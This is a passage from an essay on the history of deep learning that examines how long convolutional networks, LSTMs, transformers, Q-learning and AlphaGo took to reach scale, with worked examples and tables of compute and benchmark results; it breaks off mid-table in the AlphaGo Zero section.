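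The zip-code reader had three hidden layers and the cheque reader had seven layers in all, and each took about three days to train on ordinary processors. Hooker therefore overstates when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train deep networks with multiple layers on such processors. The hardware of the time limited the size of networks, so they could learn to recognise ten digits but not a thousand kinds of object.

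Hooker also thinks the lottery continues. Newer chips do the multiplications of present-day networks so efficiently that it has become harder to pursue other designs. She cites capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. The example is at most suggestive, because capsule networks might have lost on any hardware, and Hooker grants that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on different machines.

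If she is right, the spare compute in today's data centres will shorten the lag only for a successor that relies on the same kind of arithmetic as language models. A successor that needs very different operations could face a wait like the one convolutional networks had after 1989, though far richer companies would now have an interest in ending it.

### Would an earlier discovery have helped?

If hardware was the obstacle, finding the algorithms sooner should have made little difference. *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, probably by the pseudonymous essayist gwern, makes this point. The wiki that hosts the text credits anonymous contributors, but the text carries gwern's signature and names his 2019 newsletter as its source. That newsletter's annual summary, *2019 News*, announces an "intellectual autobiography of the past decade", which matches the content.

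According to gwern, convolution in the 1970s would have sped things up only a little, and backpropagation in the 1950s would have had almost nothing to work on. One reason he gives is a catch-22: good techniques would have justified large experiments, but researchers could find those techniques only by running many large experiments that failed. The other is what he calls an epistemic trap. A very general method does worst when computers are small, because methods with more human knowledge built in beat it. It then loses funding and researchers, and looks useless until computing is so cheap that a single GPU is enough to show that it works.

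Fukushima's neocognitron used convolution nine years before LeCun's network, and it had little effect. This only weakly supports gwern's claim about convolution, because the neocognitron wasn't trained with backpropagation.

Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and the mid-1980s, or roughly ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, a training run that took three days in 1989 would have taken about a month in 1984, most of a year in 1979 and decades in 1970 for the same money. A zip-code reader might therefore have appeared a few years sooner, but hardly in 1970. Its earlier arrival would not have brought forward AlexNet's 2012 results on photographs.

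The cheque readers are harder for gwern to explain. He expects a general method to lose to its rivals while computing power is limited, but the Bell Labs networks matched or beat the best alternatives on digits and earned money. LeCun's group did build human knowledge into them, by designing the connections around what they knew about shapes. Even after this success, most computer vision researchers remained unconvinced that the method would work on photographs, and they were right until there was enough computing power.

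The evidence on the later tricks is mixed. Older units squeeze their output into the range from −1 to 1, so their slope is nearly zero for large sums. Because backpropagation multiplies slopes, seven layers with a slope of 0.25 each multiply the error signal by 0.25⁷, or about 0.00006, ignoring the effect of the weights. Rectified units, the kind in the worked example of backpropagation, have a slope of 1 for positive sums and avoid this shrinkage. Fukushima had used such units long before AlexNet, but in Karpathy's rebuilt network they made no substantial difference on their own. Researchers with small networks had little reason to adopt them, which fits the catch-22.

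Dropout fits less well with the pattern of ideas that needed scale to be useful. It switches off a random share of the units at each training step (half of them, in the layers of AlexNet that used it), which makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images. It clearly helps even the tiny network of 1989, and so does shifting the images by a pixel. Someone at Bell Labs could have discovered either technique and benefited immediately.

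The choice of starting weights probably explains little of the delay between 1989 and 2012. The 1989 group already scaled their random starting weights to the number of inputs each unit received, and AlexNet's starting weights were simple.

### What the 23 years were spent on

| Ingredient | When it arrived | Years after 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable compute | 2006, CUDA; 2009, a network of 100 million weights on one GPU | 17 to 20 |
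| Labelled photographs | 2009, ImageNet | 20 |
| Training methods | 2012, dropout | 23 |
| Acceptance by computer vision researchers | after AlexNet's win in 2012 | 23 |

For 17 to 20 years, no ordinary laboratory could have trained a network of AlexNet's size. For just as long, there weren't enough photographs to train one on, since Li depended on internet image search and Mechanical Turk, neither of which existed in the 1990s. The two waits can't be added together because they overlap almost completely. If either had ended in 1995, the other would still have delayed the field.

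About three years of the delay remain to be explained, from 2009 to 2012. Missing technique probably explains little of it, because DanNet was winning contests in 2011, before Hinton's group published dropout. The rest came from disbelief and the ordinary work of combining the pieces. After AlexNet won, researchers in the field changed their minds within a year or two.

Disbelief may have delayed progress by more than that, since it could also have held back the compute and the data. If researchers had expected neural networks to work, they might have paid for custom chips, supercomputer time or a large labelled collection in the 1990s. Even gwern thinks that supercomputers could have produced impressive demonstrations years earlier if anyone had known the right techniques. But one reader of Understanding AI commented that the conventional wisdom had been correct, because none of the components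 worked until someone combined them.

In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy asks what could have produced AlexNet ten years earlier and finds it hard to name any single thing. He gives most of the credit to thousands of engineers who made chips faster, hard drives larger and image search possible, and describes the work of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton as "final assembly". If he is right, a single far-sighted funder could not have brought AlexNet forward by the full ten years.

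The dates in the table are solid, and so is the conclusion that AlexNet could not have been trained on the machines of 1989. Compute and data together probably account for most of the lag, though this is less certain. Any estimate of how many years a more hopeful field would have saved is close to a guess, somewhere between none and perhaps ten, because the only evidence is one history in which most people doubted the approach. A forecaster who assumes that the compute and data for a successor will already be available can fairly cut the 23 years to about three, but should expect a delay that short only if the new idea can be shown to work with resources as modest as AlexNet's, which were two graphics cards and a public contest.

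## Sequence models: LSTMs from 1997 to 2016, transformers from 2017 to 2020

LSTMs and transformers are the easiest two to compare of the five ideas usually listed. Both take in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the sounds in a recording, and either turn it into another sequence or predict what comes next. The LSTM took 19 years to get from its first journal paper to Google's translation service. Nine months later, a transformer, also built at Google, beat that system on the same public test.

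### Vanishing gradients and the memory cell

A recurrent network, the family to which LSTMs belong, reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step it combines the new input x with its own previous state h:

hₜ = f(w × hₜ₋₁ + u × xₜ)

The weights w and u stay the same throughout, so the network can read a sequence of any length. Backpropagation treats each step as one more layer. To find how the first word of a passage affected an error at the end, it multiplies together one slope for every step in between, and a passage of 100 words has about 100 of them. If each slope is 0.9, the product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the network learns almost nothing from the first word. If each is 1.1, the product is about 14,000 and training goes out of control. Sepp Hochreiter, then Schmidhuber's student in Munich, analysed this "vanishing gradient" problem in his 1991 diploma thesis. (The gradient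 is the full set of slopes.)

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published their remedy in 1997. They gave the network memory cells whose content passes from step to step by addition. In the form that later became standard, a cell works like this:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the content of the cell and g is the new content that could be added to it. The other three letters are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. The forget gate f sets how much old content stays, the input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the content the rest of the network receives. The function tanh maps the content to a value between −1 and 1.

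Suppose the network is reading "The keys on the table are missing", and one cell records whether the subject is plural. At "keys" the input gate opens and the cell stores a 1. Over the next three words the input gate i is 0 and the forget gate f is 1, so the cell keeps the 1. The output gate then opens in time for the network to predict "are" rather than "is". Along this path the slope from one step to the next is f. Over 100 steps the product of these slopes is 1 if f is 1, and 0.37 if f is 0.99, which is still plenty to learn from.

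### From artificial sequences to Google's translation service

The 1997 cell had no forget gate, which amounts to fixing f at 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested it mainly on artificial sequences, where it carried information across more than 1,000 steps. In a continuous stream of data, however, the cell keeps accumulating content until it is useless. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate in 1999, so the version Google later used dates from two years after the usual start date.

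Speech recognition also needed a way to train networks on transcripts alone. A transcript doesn't show when the speaker pronounces each letter, and labelling those times by hand is slow. In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues published connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which makes the labels unnecessary. At each time step the network outputs either a letter or a blank. A program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that "cc-a-tt" and "-caa-t" both become "cat". Training raises the combined probability of all the outputs that reduce to the correct transcript. On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences, an LSTM with CTC got 30.5 per cent of speech sounds wrong, against 35.2 per cent for the better of two conventional systems. LSTMs trained this way won handwriting recognition contests in 2009. In 2013 Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Hinton stacked several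 LSTM layers and reported an error rate of 17.7 per cent on TIMIT, then the lowest on record. Google put LSTMs into its voice search in 2015.

For translation, researchers joined two LSTMs: an encoder that reads the source sentence, and a decoder that writes the translation from the encoder's final state. Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet, and two colleagues at Google tested this on English and French in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). They scored it with BLEU, which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a human one. Their baseline used the established phrase-based method, which assembles translations from a large statistical table of phrases, and scored 33.3.

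"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" (2014) tested LSTMs on English-to-French translation. A single LSTM scored 26.2 BLEU, and feeding it the English words in reverse order raised the score to 30.6. Reversal puts the first English words next to the first French ones, which shortens the path the error signal has to travel between them. So large a gain from so simple a change suggests that the memory cells still had some trouble linking distant words. Combining five networks raised the score to 34.8, the first time a purely neural system had beaten a phrase-based baseline on a large translation task. One GPU processed about 1,700 words a second, which was too slow, so the researchers split the model across eight.

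Google's production system followed two years later. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described an encoder and a decoder with eight LSTM layers each. When people compared translations side by side, they found 60 per cent fewer errors on average than in Google's existing phrase-based system. The test used isolated, simple sentences, so the gain on ordinary documents may have been smaller.

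Much of the 19 years was again spent waiting for computing power. Google's English–German network took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. A desktop computer of 1997 would have needed some 7,000 years, even on the generous assumption that it could do a hundred million operations a second. Public collections with tens of millions of translated sentences didn't exist in 1997 either. But the LSTM was also missing more ideas than the convolutional network had been. The 1989 zip-code reader had nearly the same design as AlexNet, whereas the 1997 LSTM had no forget gate, no way to learn from unaligned speech and no encoder–decoder arrangement. CTC gave good results on the processors of 2006, so earlier invention alone might have saved a few of those years.

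### How attention works

The 2014 encoder had to pack every sentence, whatever its length, into one fixed-size list of numbers. In September of that year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a method that avoided this. Their decoder weights the encoder's state for each source word by how much that word matters for the next word of the translation. Google's 2016 system used this method, called attention, alongside its LSTM layers.

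Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent layers and kept the attention. In their design, the transformer, the words of a sentence attend to one another. The network uses learned weights to compute a query, a key and a value from each word. It then compares a word's query with every word's key to determine how much of each value to pass to that word. In a real transformer each query, key and value is a list of numbers, but one number apiece is enough to show the steps.

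To update "barked" in "the dog barked", the network multiplies that word's query, say 2, by each word's key to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

| Word | Key | Score (2 × key) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
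| dog | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.7 |
| barked | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.5 |

The new number for "barked" is the sum of the last column, about 7.1, and most of it comes from "dog". The verb now carries information about who did the barking. For lists of numbers, and for all the words at once, the same calculation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each query. The formula divides by √d because longer queries and keys give larger scores, and the slope of softmax is almost zero when scores are very large. The transformer runs eight of these calculations in parallel in each layer, so that a word can attend to different things in each one. Attention does not account for word order, so the network also adds a code for each word's position.

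The row for "barked" doesn't depend on the results for "the" or "dog", so a GPU can compute all three rows at the same time. An LSTM can't start on the third word until it has finished the second, which leaves most of the GPU idle. During training the complete text is already available, so a transformer can predict every word in it at once, provided that each prediction uses only the words before it. When it writes new text, it still has to produce one token after another. The distance between words also matters less, because a signal passes between any two words in one step, whereas in an LSTM it passes through every word in between.

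The computation in each attention layer grows with the square of the number of words, so attention needs less computation than recurrence only when a sequence has fewer words than there are numbers representing each word. The standard 2017 transformer used 512 numbers per word, far more than the number of words in a typical sentence. Vaswani and colleagues also replaced Bahdanau's scoring rule, a small neural network, with plain multiplication, because existing software ran large matrix multiplications much faster. They designed the transformer to suit the hardware that was already dominant, which gave it the advantage Hooker calls winning the hardware lottery.

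The payoff was visible in the first paper. The figures below come from its comparison with Google's 2016 system.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Operations to train for German |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, single network | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| LSTM, several networks combined | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, standard size | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

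On German, the large transformer beat a single LSTM network by 3.8 points with the same amount of arithmetic. The standard transformer beat the combined LSTMs on German with about a fiftieth of the arithmetic, but did worse than them on French. Training the large transformer took three and a half days on eight GPUs. This comparison comes from the transformer's designers, but *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a set of tests for comparing hardware, also reports that the LSTM system was less accurate on the German task. The benchmark's designers included the LSTM system anyway, to represent the many applications that still ran on recurrent networks.

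### From the first transformer to GPT-3

The 2017 transformer was a translation system. In June 2018 OpenAI published GPT-1, which used only the decoder half of that design and learned to predict the next token in several thousand unpublished books. A little further training on labelled examples adapted it to tasks such as answering questions. Google's BERT, which learned by filling in hidden words, set records on eleven language tasks that October, and a year later Google was using it in Search. GPT-2, published in February 2019, learned from web pages and could attempt some tasks without labelled examples.

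GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they had reached it from GPT-2 by "relatively straightforward scaling up". With no examples in the input, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, and GPT-3 scored 81.5. With a few examples, GPT-3 reached 85 without any change to its weights for the task.

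Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, about 14,000 times as many as the large transformer of 2017. The eight GPUs that trained the 2017 model would have needed around 130 years to train GPT-3. The dates suggest, however, that the three years between the two models were not spent raising money and building machines.

| Period | Months | Growth in weights | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to June 2018 | 12 | little | From translation to general language modelling |
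| June 2018 to February 2019 | 8 | about 15 times | Web text; first tasks without labelled examples |
| February 2019 to May 2020 | 15 | about 117 times | Scaling laws; much larger computers |

OpenAI trained GPT-1 for about a month on eight GPUs, the same number that Vaswani and colleagues had used. The first year was therefore almost entirely research, in which the researchers had to find a task that let a transformer learn from unlimited text. Funding and hardware can account for at most the last 15 months. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019, and in May 2020 it announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs that it had built for OpenAI.

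Even those 15 months weren't spent waiting for better chips. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which was announced in May 2017, a month before the transformer paper came out. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern puts the cost of the training run at about $5 million and notes that GPT-3 used only twice as much compute as OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had finished in 2017. At least one company could therefore have trained something close to GPT-3 that year, but it had no good reason to spend so much on predicting text.

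In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a reason to train larger models. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, not counting those that only encode words and positions. They found that the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, fell along a smooth curve as the number of weights grew, by about 5 per cent with each doubling. OpenAI could now estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying to train it. This work was also research, and it used models trained with earlier funding, so the 15 months can't be neatly divided into time spent on research and time spent on paying for scale.

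The bet still looked risky even to people who favoured it. Gwern had expected the gains to be tailing off by 100 billion weights and was surprised when they weren't. He also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up two years later, he recalls that the GPT-3 paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing" and that most researchers found it disappointing. The paper won a best-paper award within half a year, but in May 2022 he still called scaling a minority approach.

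ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3. In the meantime OpenAI had used human feedback to train versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and gwern describes ChatGPT as a slightly better version of these with a more convenient web page. He had predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to such models, and later called this prediction his most important mistake. He writes that nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be.

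This history fits poorly with the claim on Astral Codex Ten that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. The fastest growth took 15 of the 65 months. A company that had known in June 2017 exactly what to build might have had GPT-3 in a year or two, so having large data centres today would shorten a lag like the transformer's by less than the 14,000-fold increase suggests.

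The same dates show how far apart the two cases are for each kind of end date.

| End date | LSTM, from 1997 | Transformer, from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| First major benchmark win | 12 years (handwriting, 2009) | 0 years (translation, 2017) |
| Dominant use in its field | about 19 years (translation, 2016) | 1 to 2 years (language tests, 2018–19) |
| Mass deployment | 18 years (voice search, 2015) | 2 years (Google Search, 2019) |

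GPT-3 doesn't fit any of these rows. By 2020 most leading language systems already used transformers, and GPT-3 showed that a very large one could do tasks for which nobody had trained it. The familiar figure of three years measures the time from 2017 to that discovery. If anything, it overstates how long transformers took to become dominant.

### Advantages that grow with scale

An experiment with small networks might not have shown the transformer's advantage, which would partly explain why nobody found it earlier.

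Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with the same limit of 1,024 tokens per passage, and compared models with equal numbers of weights. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, because they made less use of the preceding text. A researcher who tested both designs only on very short passages would have seen little reason to switch to transformers.

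Byrnes cites this comparison in *Foom & Doom 1* as evidence that performance can depend on compute in quite different ways for different methods. The graph is somewhat indirect evidence for that claim, since its horizontal axis shows the number of weights, not compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made the comparison directly in terms of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

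They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same web text, and tuned the step size separately for each design. They then took the best loss that each design reached at each level of compute C, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. What remained followed a power law:

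LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The exponents matter most because the transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, and its lead therefore widens. Gundlach and colleagues express this lead as how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer.

| Where they compare | Extra compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Loss 3.4 above the minimum | 7.9 times |
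| Loss 2.5 above the minimum | 29 times |
| Typical compute of 2017 | about 77 times |
| Typical compute of 2023 | 352 times |

The last row uses an older style of transformer, with the ratio of weights to data that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. The two exponents imply that the lead grows by a factor of 10^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about 1.9, for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

Extended to smaller amounts of compute, the same equations give equal losses at roughly 10¹³ operations, or about a day of computing on the 1997 desktop computer. If the curves held that far down, someone who had thought of the transformer in 1997 and tested it against an LSTM would have found no difference worth reporting. The fits start at 10¹⁶ operations, so this is only a guess about a range nobody measured, but it shows how an idea could look pointless on one generation of machines and easily beat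 the alternatives on another.

The exponents come from close fits, but the models are tiny by present standards, and the figures for 2017 and 2023 extend the lines far beyond them. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the exponents by a quarter, their estimate of the total efficiency gain from LSTMs to the models of 2023, originally 3,360 times, ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. They also acknowledge that people have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

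Following earlier practice, they sent the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTM, although the passages were 128 tokens long. This setting deserves particular suspicion because it makes it harder for an LSTM to learn links between distant words, which is where Kaplan and colleagues found it weak. But 128-token passages also give the transformer little chance to benefit from its strength over long distances. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than any of the multiples, and it agrees with Kaplan's independent comparison.

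Gundlach and colleagues also tested a "retro" transformer, built by undoing four improvements that researchers had made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. Most later refinements therefore save about the same proportion of compute at any size, and the change in slope came with the move from recurrence to attention.

The same thing had happened to recurrent networks when they were new. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained a recurrent translation system and a phrase-based one on different amounts of English–Spanish text. With about a thousandth of the data, the recurrent system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. With all of it, the recurrent system won by 31.1 to 28.4. A small trial in 2000 would therefore have given researchers good reason to dismiss neural translation.

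Gundlach and colleagues conclude that some undiscovered methods may do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. Researchers would then reject these methods after small trials, unless someone paid for a large run without good evidence that it would work. This could add years to the time a successor takes to reach scale. The transformer did not have this problem, because by 2017 an ordinary experiment used eight GPUs for a few days, and its advantage was already large at that scale.

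Byrnes, by contrast, thinks that human-level AI will need about as much computing power as one gaming GPU provides, even for training, and a thousand times less training compute than language models used in 2022. The history of sequence models supports his general point that a new method can have its own curve. But it includes no method that looked unimpressive in small trials and then overtook the leading one by needing a tiny fraction of the compute at the largest scale. A successor as efficient as he describes ought to be easier to notice than the transformer was.

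### What the transformer inherited

Vaswani and colleagues discarded the LSTM itself but kept most of what researchers had built around it.

| Part of the 2017 system | Where it came from | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Translation with recurrent networks | 2014 |
| Attention | Translation with recurrent networks | 2014 |
| Dropout | Image recognition | 2012 |
| Adam, the rule for adjusting weights | General deep learning | 2014 |
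| Splitting rare words into pieces | Translation with recurrent networks | 2015 |
| Residual connections, which skip layers | Image recognition | 2015 |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps numbers in a steady range | General deep learning, including recurrent networks | 2016 |
| Test sentences and most training data | Public translation contest | 2014 |

Self-attention, which relates the positions in a sequence to one another, was already in use for reading comprehension and summarising. "Attention Is All You Need" proposed relying on attention alone, and added parallel sets of attention calculations and a way to mark word order. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the eight people who developed the transformer, had also worked on Google's LSTM translation system.

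Transformers use the LSTM's central idea in another form. Each part of a transformer layer adds its output to its input, x + F(x), so the error signal has a direct path with a slope of 1, as it does through a memory cell with an open forget gate. Schmidhuber's group applied the LSTM's gates to very deep networks in 2015. Later that year, image researchers introduced residual connections, which work the same way without gates.

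The transformer's start date is as debatable as backpropagation's. The lag to GPT-3 in 2020 is three years from the 2017 transformer paper, or six from Bahdanau's attention in 2014. Schmidhuber would start in 1991, when he published a network that does roughly the same calculation as attention without the softmax step. That would make the lag 29 years, longer than any in the usual list.

The transformer took three years to reach scale, which is a better guide to how long the last step of an old idea takes than to how long a new idea takes. By 2017 neural translation had a public test, a large training set, working software, a suitable chip and a company already selling the result. The transformer replaced one component of that system, and its designers could measure the improvement within days. The LSTM had none of these advantages in 1997, and its supporters spent much of the next 19 years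 building them or waiting for them.

But the last step, from LSTMs to transformers, was large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains they could trace up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. A major idea can therefore reach scale quickly. The lag depends on how much of the existing system the idea can use, so applying the three-year figure to a successor assumes that it too could use the data, tests, software and chips of the method it replaces.

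## Deep Q-learning and AlphaGo

The usual list has one other three-year lag, between a 2013 program that played Atari video games and AlphaGo's 2016 win over a Go champion. DeepMind built both systems, with several of the same researchers, and both learned at least partly from their own play. But AlphaGo didn't use Q-learning, the Atari program's method, so this lag doesn't show how long a single method took to reach scale.

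### How Q-learning works

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in his Cambridge doctoral thesis of May 1989. Other researchers soon learned of it. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls that Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, happened to be visiting his college that spring, read a draft and became his examiner. Richard Sutton also commented on a draft.

Q(s, a) is a program's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s and then always acts as well as it can. Later rewards count for less, because a factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With accurate estimates, playing well is easy: the program takes the action with the highest Q. It starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after each action:

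new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

r is the reward the program just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the program's estimate of the value of the best action there. As in backpropagation, η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a program is playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. It estimates that moving left is worth 4. It moves left, scores 1 point and reaches a situation whose best action it values at 5. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1:

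target = 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

new Q = 4 + 0.1 × (5.5 − 4) = 4.15

The next time the program updates the move that led here, it will use 4.15 instead of 4. Over many games, the value of a point spreads back to the earlier moves that made it possible, without anyone labeling moves as right or wrong. The program also has to pick a random move now and then, or it would never correct a low estimate for a good move.

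Basic Q-learning keeps a table with a separate number for every action in every situation. This works for small puzzles, but the Atari program's input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and exactly the same input would rarely occur twice. A neural network can replace the table because it gives similar estimates for similar screens.

### From 1989 to the Atari games

Researchers tried this combination almost immediately. Bradtke, writing in the early 1990s, cites work from 1990 and 1992 that used backpropagation to train networks to estimate Q. At about the same time, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used a related method and a network with one hidden layer. It learned backgammon by playing against itself and became better than the best human players.

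*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) describes how the field then lost confidence. Similar programs for chess, Go and checkers did worse than TD-Gammon, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Theorists also showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates move further and further from the truth. Most researchers turned to simpler formulas, which had better convergence guarantees but relied on hand-designed features.

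The instability has three causes. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so the network trains on long runs of almost the same example. The network's actions also determine its later training examples, so if it starts moving left more often, most of the new examples come from the left of the screen. Finally, the target in the update depends on the network's own estimates. Raising the value of one screen from 4 to 4.15 also tends to raise the value of the next screen, which looks similar, and this raises the target again.

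DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) combined Q-learning with three things that made it work:

- **A convolutional network.** It took in the last four frames and gave a Q-value for every possible action at once. Mnih and colleagues used the GPU code from the AlexNet paper, and cropped the game screens to squares because the code required it.
- **Experience replay.** The program stored its most recent million frames of play and trained on random samples from them, which broke up the runs of similar frames. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) traces this technique to work by Long-Ji Lin in 1992.
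- **A target network.** A frozen copy of the network calculated the targets, and the program replaced it with a fresh copy only at intervals, so the targets stayed still in between. DeepMind added this after the 2013 paper.

Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely without replay.

The 2013 version played seven games. The human scores below are an expert's median scores after about two hours of play on each game. The last column gives DQN's gain over random play as a percentage of the expert's gain.

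| Game | Random play | Human expert | DQN | DQN's gain relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

DQN beat the expert on three games and every earlier method on six. On the seventh, Space Invaders, a system with a hand-designed object detector did better. Mnih and colleagues attribute DQN's three weakest results to those games' need for long-term strategy.

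*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, February 2015) reported results on 49 games. DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them. On 29 it passed the paper's threshold for "human-level", which was 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score, measured as in the table. A separate network learned each game, though all had the same design and settings. Each network trained on about 38 days of play, over 450 times as long as the tester's two hours of practice. DQN still did very badly at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-term planning.

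### How AlphaGo worked

A Go position typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, too many for any computer to check. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to narrow the search.

The policy network gives a probability for each legal move. It began with imitation learning, on 30 million positions from games that people had played on an internet server, and learned to predict the human move 57 per cent of the time. The best previous result was 44 per cent. It then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights with a policy gradient:

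change in w ∝ z × ∂log p(a|s)/∂w

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave move a in position s, and z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. Training makes every move the network played in a won game slightly more likely, and every move it played in a lost game slightly less likely. This punishes some good moves and rewards some bad ones, but the errors tend to cancel out over many games. After this training, the network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the version trained only to imitate human players.

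The value network predicts the winner from a board position. When Silver and colleagues trained it on the human games, it memorised them, with an error of 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network had far fewer independent examples than positions. Silver and colleagues then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. Its errors on training positions and new ones were then almost equal, at about 0.23.

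AlphaGo chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which used both networks. The search simulated many games from the current position. At each step, it added a bonus to each move's average result so far and followed the move with the highest total. The bonus was proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search had tried it.

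Suppose move A has an average result of 0.55, a probability (P) of 0.4 and nine tries (N), while move B has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and one try. If the bonus is P / (1 + N), A scores 0.55 + 0.04 = 0.59 and B scores 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65. The search explores B next, although A has the higher average so far. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of a very fast game played from there to the end. After the search, it plays the move it tried most often.

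AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained only to imitate people than with the stronger one that had also learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves. The published system used the imitation network, so self-play affected its moves only through the value network.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap, which people had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant 78th move, which AlphaGo followed with a mistake.

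### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described its training method in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network proposed moves and predicted the winner, and a tree search used these outputs to find better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then moved the network's proposals towards the search's choices and its predictions towards the games' actual results. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

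AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to none. A larger network, trained for 40 days, played in the tournament that produced the ratings below. A lead of 200 points means about a 75 per cent chance of winning.

| Version | Best-known result | Used human games? | Rating |
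|---|---|---|---|
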